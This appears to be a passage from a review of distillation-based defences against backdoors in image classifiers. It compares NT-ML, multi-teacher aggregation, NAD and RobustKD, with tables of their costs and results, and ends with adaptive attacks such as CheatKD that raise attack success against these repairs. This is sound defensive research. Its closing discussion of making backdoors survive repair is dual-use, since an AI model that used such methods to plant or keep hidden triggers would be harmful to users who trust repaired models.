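Huo and Wolter's defence, NT-ML, is for users who train a model on data from an untrusted source. It starts with ordinary training, which implants the backdoor. Suppose the attacker has added a trigger to pictures of dogs and labelled them "truck". The model learns to classify these pictures as "truck", but it usually still ranks "dog" second. In a BadNets test, the correct class was among the top two predictions for over 80% of triggered images.

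The user then trains a second model on the first one's probabilities, leaving out the class named in the label. For a poisoned dog image labelled "truck", this removes "truck" and leaves mostly "dog". The second model is a little less accurate and its backdoor is weaker, but how much the backdoor weakens varies greatly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell only from 97.9% to 91.2% for BadNets, and from 100.0% to 45.9% for the label-consistent attack.

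Finally, both models train together on a small clean set. The second copies the first's output probabilities, and the first copies the second's internal features. Huo and Wolter also tried fixing one model as the teacher. Students of the first model were accurate but kept the backdoor, while students of the second lost much of the backdoor but also much of their accuracy. Training both models together reduced the average ASR over six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 3.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0%.

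Unlike NAD, this method worked slightly better with raw features (average ASR 3.3%) than with attention maps (3.5%), so matching raw features can be useful for repair. The two models here were trained differently, so their raw features may differ enough to be worth copying.

NT-ML can't help a user who downloads an already trained teacher, because the second model has to train on the original poisoned data. It would suit a company that trains its own teacher on labels from an outside firm, the situation INK exploits. Huo and Wolter didn't test INK or distil the repaired model into a smaller one.

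### Averaging several suspect teachers

A user who can't find one trustworthy teacher could combine several untrustworthy ones, hoping that their backdoors respond to different triggers. Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) tested this in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, using seven backdoored ResNet-34 models with different triggers but the same target. They averaged the models' logits, trained an intermediate model to match the average on clean images, and distilled that model into a smaller student. This method copies only outputs, not internal features.

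| CIFAR-10 | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2.9% | 85.3% |
| Majority vote of the seven | 5.1% | 83.1% |
| Intermediate model | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| Student | 5.4% | 66.8% |

The 2.6% result that the abstract gives for CIFAR-10 comes from the intermediate model, not the student. The student's ASR is no better than that of a simple majority vote, and its accuracy is 16 points lower. Its advantage is that it has only 2.8 million parameters, compared with about 57 million for the seven models together. On MNIST, the student had an ASR of 0.1% and an accuracy of 98.9%.

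The experiment also lacks a comparison with a student distilled from just one of the seven teachers. That student might have had a similar ASR, because the triggers were patches and blended images, which usually don't transfer through distillation on clean data. If so, adding the other six teachers didn't make the student safer.

### What the defences cost

The results in the next table come from different attacks, datasets and networks, so they are only roughly comparable. The accuracy loss is relative to ordinary feature distillation for RobustKD and to a clean model for the seven teachers.

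| Defence | Extra work | Clean data in the tests | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Two short training runs | 5% of the training set | 2.7 points on average; 2.6 to 5.4 in students of BackWeak teachers |
| RobustKD | Adjusting masks during distillation | Clean, labelled images | 2.5 points on average |
| NT-ML | A second full model, then joint training | 5% of the training set | 0.4 to 5.3 points, depending on the dataset |
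| Seven teachers | Seven models and an intermediate one | 4,000 to 4,800 images | 0.5 points on MNIST, 18.5 on CIFAR-10 |

NAD takes the least compute for someone who already has a suspect teacher. Training NT-ML's second model adds roughly 70% to ordinary training time, going by Huo and Wolter's timings, and the joint training adds more.

All of these experiments used convolutional image classifiers. NAD's attention map would be easy to compute for a transformer, by summing the squared entries of the vector for each image patch or word, but the experiments didn't test whether matching these maps would remove a transformer's backdoor.

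### Attackers who expect the defence

Li and colleagues moved the BadNets trigger to the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are, so that it would shift the attention map less. NAD still reduced the ASR to between 4% and 6%. This was a mild test, since the attacker changed only the trigger's position and brightness. Someone who controls the teacher's training could adapt the attack much further, for example by simulating the repair during training and optimising the backdoor to survive it.

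Chen, Zhao and colleagues also added a term to CheatKD that keeps feature variance low. Against RobustKD, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 4.3% to 14.4% for a small WideResNet student and from 3.3% to 12.9% for a ResNet-56 student. The highest ASR among four students was 19.4%. The researchers don't report how well the modified attack works under ordinary distillation, so RobustKD's remaining protection may be partly due to the modified attack being weaker.

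Huo and Wolter suggest future research on attacks that defeat distillation-based defences. Wang and Zhao expect such attacks to be difficult when the attacker doesn't know the user's data or settings. They add that attacks such as ADBA and SCAR may appear to withstand repair because their triggers can fool models that have no backdoor, so even a perfectly repaired teacher could produce a vulnerable student. A user would need to make the student itself resistant to such triggers, which none of these repair methods is designed to do.
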